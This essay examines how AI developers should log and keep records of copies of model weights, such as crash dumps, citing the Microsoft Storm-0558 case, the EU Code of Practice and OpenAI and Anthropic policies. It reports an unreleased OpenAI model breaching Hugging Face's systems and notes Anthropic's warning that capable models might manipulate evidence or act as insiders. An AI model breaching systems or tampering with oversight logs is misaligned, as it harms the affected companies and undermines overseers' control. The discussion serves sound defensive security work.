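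The record should also show whether each crash dump contained weights, since a log of the dump's movements does not. An AI developer can scan each dump for fingerprints of its weights, store the result with the log entry, and then delete the dump. Without a scan, the developer has to either lose the evidence or keep dumps that a thief could find. If 1,000 servers each crashed once a year, keeping the dumps would add 125 TB of stored weights a year.

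Changes to the dump settings need their own record. An engineer can switch on full GPU dumps for an hour, send one straight to another program and switch them off again, and a later search for dump files would find nothing.

The developer also needs evidence that its logging worked. If a logger writes an entry every minute even when nothing happens, a three-hour gap shows that the logger failed or somebody stopped it. Without such entries, an empty log could mean either that nobody made a dump or that a dump went unrecorded.

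None of this reliably detects an intruder who controls a server's operating system and copies the server's memory with their own tool. The most useful remaining record is the log of outbound traffic, provided the developer keeps it on a machine the intruder does not control.

### From what date should two years count?

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping records of access to a key while the key is active and for at least two years after it expires. Weights have no expiry date, and evidence of a theft may surface years later.

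An example with invented dates shows how much the starting point matters. A developer releases a model on 1 June 2025, and a thief copies the weights on 1 September 2025. The developer withdraws the model on 1 June 2027 and deletes its last copy on 1 December 2027. On 1 December 2028 another company publishes equally capable weights. The first sign of the theft appears on 1 March 2030.

| Retention rule | When the developer may delete the record of the theft | Does the record survive until 1 March 2030? |
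|---|---|---|
| Two years after each entry | 1 September 2027 | No |
| Two years after the model leaves service | 1 June 2029 | No |
| Two years after the developer deletes its last copy | 1 December 2029 | No |
| Two years after equally capable weights become public | 1 December 2030 | Yes |
| Ten years after release | 1 June 2035 | Yes |

The fourth rule fits the Board's reasoning best. Just as a key is no longer worth stealing once servers reject it, weights are no longer worth stealing, at least for their capabilities, once anyone can download an equally capable model. The two years should start then.

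Deciding when that has happened is difficult. The EU's code uses a similar test for its security duties, exempting a model that is less capable than one whose weights are public. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at something dangerous that its developer withheld. Decisions about how long to keep records should therefore be based on a comparison of the models' most dangerous abilities, and someone other than the developer should check that comparison.

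A developer cannot know that date in advance, so it also needs a fixed minimum. Ten years from release is sensible because the Board suggested at least that long for some valuable logs, and a fixed period is simple to check. If the model still has an ability that no downloadable model has when the ten years end, the developer should keep the records for longer.

A stolen copy of a model still works after the developer withdraws or sells the original. Withdrawal is therefore a poor date from which to count how long access records are kept, even though companies already treat it as an event. The UK government has added an end-of-life principle to its code of practice on AI security, covering the decommissioning of a model and the transfer of its ownership. The developer should record both events. After a sale, the new owner also needs the old access records, or the history will be split between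 two companies.

Logging has to begin before a model is released, because developers save partly trained versions during training, and a late one may be almost as valuable as the finished model. Developers also adapt one model into many versions, and a thief with the original may be able to produce something close to a later version. The original's access records should therefore be kept for as long as any version closely based on it is worth stealing.

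Short retention would also hide a slow theft. If a model were split across eight GPUs and a thief collected the eight shares from separate dumps over 14 months, a one-year retention limit would delete the record of the first share before the thief took the last. Investigators could then prove the theft of only part of the model.

### What does the EU's code require?

The most detailed public commitments are in Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers may meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the code or in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission can begin requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering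 recalls.

Five of the code's security measures bear directly on copies of weights.

| Subject | Operative words | What they would mean for a dump |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" | A dump that contains weights belongs in the registry, but the developer has to know it exists |
| Copying | "alerts in case of copying to unmanaged devices" | No alert if the developer manages the debugging system |
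| Decryption | "only decrypted for legitimate use to non-persistent memory" | An unencrypted dump on disk would break this promise |
| Weights in use | "implementing confidential computing as appropriate" | The virtual machine's own operating system could still make a readable dump |
| Software | "thorough review of any software interfaces with access to model parameters" | A review could catch a debugger or snapshot tool, if the developer counts it as an interface |

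The decryption measure is the closest the code comes to a rule on crash dumps. Non-persistent memory, unlike a disk, loses its contents when the power goes off. A developer that followed the measure literally would have to disable full dumps, keep them in memory or encrypt them as they are written to disk.

In Microsoft's theory, staff moved the crash dump to a debugging environment that Microsoft ran. An alert for unmanaged devices would therefore not have sounded until the thief took the file out, and perhaps not then.

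The security appendix does not mention dumps, and it does not require developers to log each access to weights or to keep such logs for any period. The code's two retention rules cover other documents. Developers must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, and descriptions of a model's design, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The ten-year list includes measures against misuse but not the security measures that protect weights.

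The five-year rule cannot help with a theft that nobody has noticed, since there is no incident to document. A recital says that information leading up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer becomes aware of it, so developers should track relevant information beforehand. But the list of security measures does not include access logs.

The code's definition of exfiltration is also open to dispute. It covers access to or transfer of weights "from their secure storage", which on a strict reading excludes a copy taken from a running server. A regulator would have good grounds to reject that reading, because another recital calls for interpreting the code by its purpose. The definition of insider threats is more helpful because it includes "accidental model leakage", such as when an engineer moves a dump without knowing what is in it.

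Developers can replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives, but they must justify the substitutes in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The public may see only a summary of the report.

### What have OpenAI and Anthropic promised?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company protects unreleased weights with "encryption (at rest and in transit), continuous monitoring, and access controls", and lists "detailed logging" as one example of those controls. Data at rest is in storage, and data in transit is moving between machines. Weights that a GPU is using are in neither state, and that is when a memory dump copies them.

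The sentence does not specify which events OpenAI logs or how long it keeps the entries. OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, so its practice may go further. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May as both its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The EU code lets developers remove details that would weaken their security, so an outsider can't tell from the missing detail whether OpenAI records dumps.

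California's law gives outsiders a published promise to compare with a company's conduct, but someone still has to see the company's records to do so.

The framework also commits OpenAI to determining the "root cause, scope, and impact" of safety incidents it investigates. If model weights were stolen, the company's ability to do so would depend on what it had recorded beforehand.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its other main policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

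The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has broader wording on logs. Anthropic plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would "gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities" and have AI analyse them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders.

Centralised logs would help with the hardest part of the dump example, joining entries from different systems. But what the logs cover depends on what counts as an AI-development activity. Servers that answer customers' questions hold many of the copies of the weights in memory, and repairing such a server is arguably operations, not development. The passage also gives no retention period and does not mention dumps.

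The commitment is weaker than "we will" implies. Anthropic lists it among its plans for AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams, and draws those plans from its safety roadmap and other parts of the policy. It describes the roadmap's goals as public goals against which it will grade itself, and "not hard commitments". It also covers legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy may not contain every promise it has made about weights.

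### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reported. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that this incident and early evidence of another model's hacking ability had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment during training. Investigating such a breach requires OpenAI's records of what its model did and Hugging Face's records of what happened on its systems. Microsoft had comparable records of how Storm-0558 used the 2016 key, but none of how the key left its systems. Records of a model's actions might likewise not show that a server's memory had been copied.

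### What should an outside reviewer ask?

The Microsoft case suggests five questions for anyone who checks a developer's claims about its weights.

| Question | Evidence to request | Answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone make a dump on a machine that holds weights? | Settings from a sample of running servers, and the history of changes to them | A written ban with no technical block behind it |
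| Where do dumps and snapshots go? | A list of destinations, and a search of each for fingerprints of the weights | A list that stops at the edge of the production network |
| Does the developer log the event? | The entries for a test dump made during the review | Logs of storage access only |
| How long does it keep the entries? | The oldest surviving entry of each type | A retention policy with no old entries to match |
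| Has it corrected any earlier statement? | Past public statements, with the evidence for each claim | No record of which claims were inferences |

The first question is about settings because a reviewer can learn little from rules alone. Microsoft's rules in 2021 allowed staff to move crash dumps, and its later descriptions of the new limits are inconsistent. A reviewer who checks the settings on the servers does not have to decide which description is right.

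A developer that says it has kept its logs for three years should be able to produce an entry from three years ago. The reviewer should also ask when the retention policy began, since a ten-year rule adopted last year cannot restore entries that were already deleted.

The last question matters because a mistaken account can end an inquiry early. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that its technical investigation "has concluded", but it kept investigating and then found that its account was wrong. For each event in such a statement, a reviewer can ask whether the company has a record of it or has inferred it. This can also reveal omissions. According to the Board, the US cybersecurity agency CISA studied Microsoft's public statements and found gaps, including whether the intruders could have reached other keys.

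A single practical test would cover the first four questions. The reviewer loads a model with random weights onto a server, crashes the server and lets an engineer move the crash dump, without warning the security team. The next day, the reviewer asks the team how many copies of that model exist and where they are. Microsoft set its own teams a similar standard in 2023. Repeating the question a year later, after everyone has deleted the files, would test whether the records had been kept.

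The EU's *Code of Practice* only partly provides for outside review. It calls for independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a developer that trusts its own staff may decide it needs none. If a developer commissions a review, the AI Office should receive any available report.

The code is stricter about reporting after a theft. Developers must tell the AI Office about a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement. They must state what they don't yet know and update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Microsoft's mistaken account of the crash dump went uncorrected for 188 days. Under the code's timetable, the company would have had to send a regulator six updates in that time, and could have corrected its account in any of them.

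However, a developer can count an incident as resolved once it has taken corrective measures, even if it has not found the cause. The final report must include a root cause analysis, but the code describes that analysis mainly in terms of the model's outputs, which fits an accident caused by an AI system better than a theft by people who copied the weights.

### Objections to keeping these records

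Volume and cost are weak objections to keeping the most important records. If 1,000 servers each reload a model once a month, and each of their eight GPUs produces a 1 KB entry per reload, the log grows by 96 MB a year, or just under 1 GB in ten years. Records of crashes, snapshots and file moves would add little.

A full record of file access in the debugging environment is larger. If 5,000 engineers each open 1,000 files a day and each entry takes 500 bytes, the log grows by 2.5 GB a day, or about 9 TB over ten years. That is roughly the size of nine copies of the trillion-parameter model's weights, and a company that runs 1,000 such servers can afford to store it.

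Staff time is a bigger constraint than storage, because few organisations can follow up every alert as the State Department did. The developer can keep most entries in cheap storage for later investigations and have staff review only the rare ones. At about three crashes a day, one person could look at every dump.

A stronger objection from engineers is that controls on dumps will slow repairs. Requiring two people to approve each dump could prolong an outage at 3 a.m., when one engineer is on duty. If that happens often, engineers will look for ways around the rule, as Microsoft has acknowledged its own staff do with awkward security requirements. But recording a dump need not delay it. The developer can let the engineer make the dump immediately inside the protected network, alert the security team automatically, and require approval only for moving the file out, which is usually less urgent.

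The logs would also attract intruders. A complete log would show a thief where all the weights are, and a thief who could edit it could erase the evidence of the theft. Developers should therefore store the log on a separate system, with different administrators, and let few people read it.

They can also make edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each entry. If an intruder changes entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41, and the intruder has to rewrite the last 60 entries to hide the change. If an outside party already holds the hash of entry 100, the rewritten log will not match it. This does not help if the intruder stops an entry from being written, which is why the logger's regular entries matter.

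Anthropic wants AI to search its logs for insider threats, and it counts AI systems among those insiders. It also warns that highly capable models might manipulate the evidence that people use to judge them. A model that analyses the logs should therefore be able to read them but not change or delete them, and people should check a sample of the entries it dismisses.
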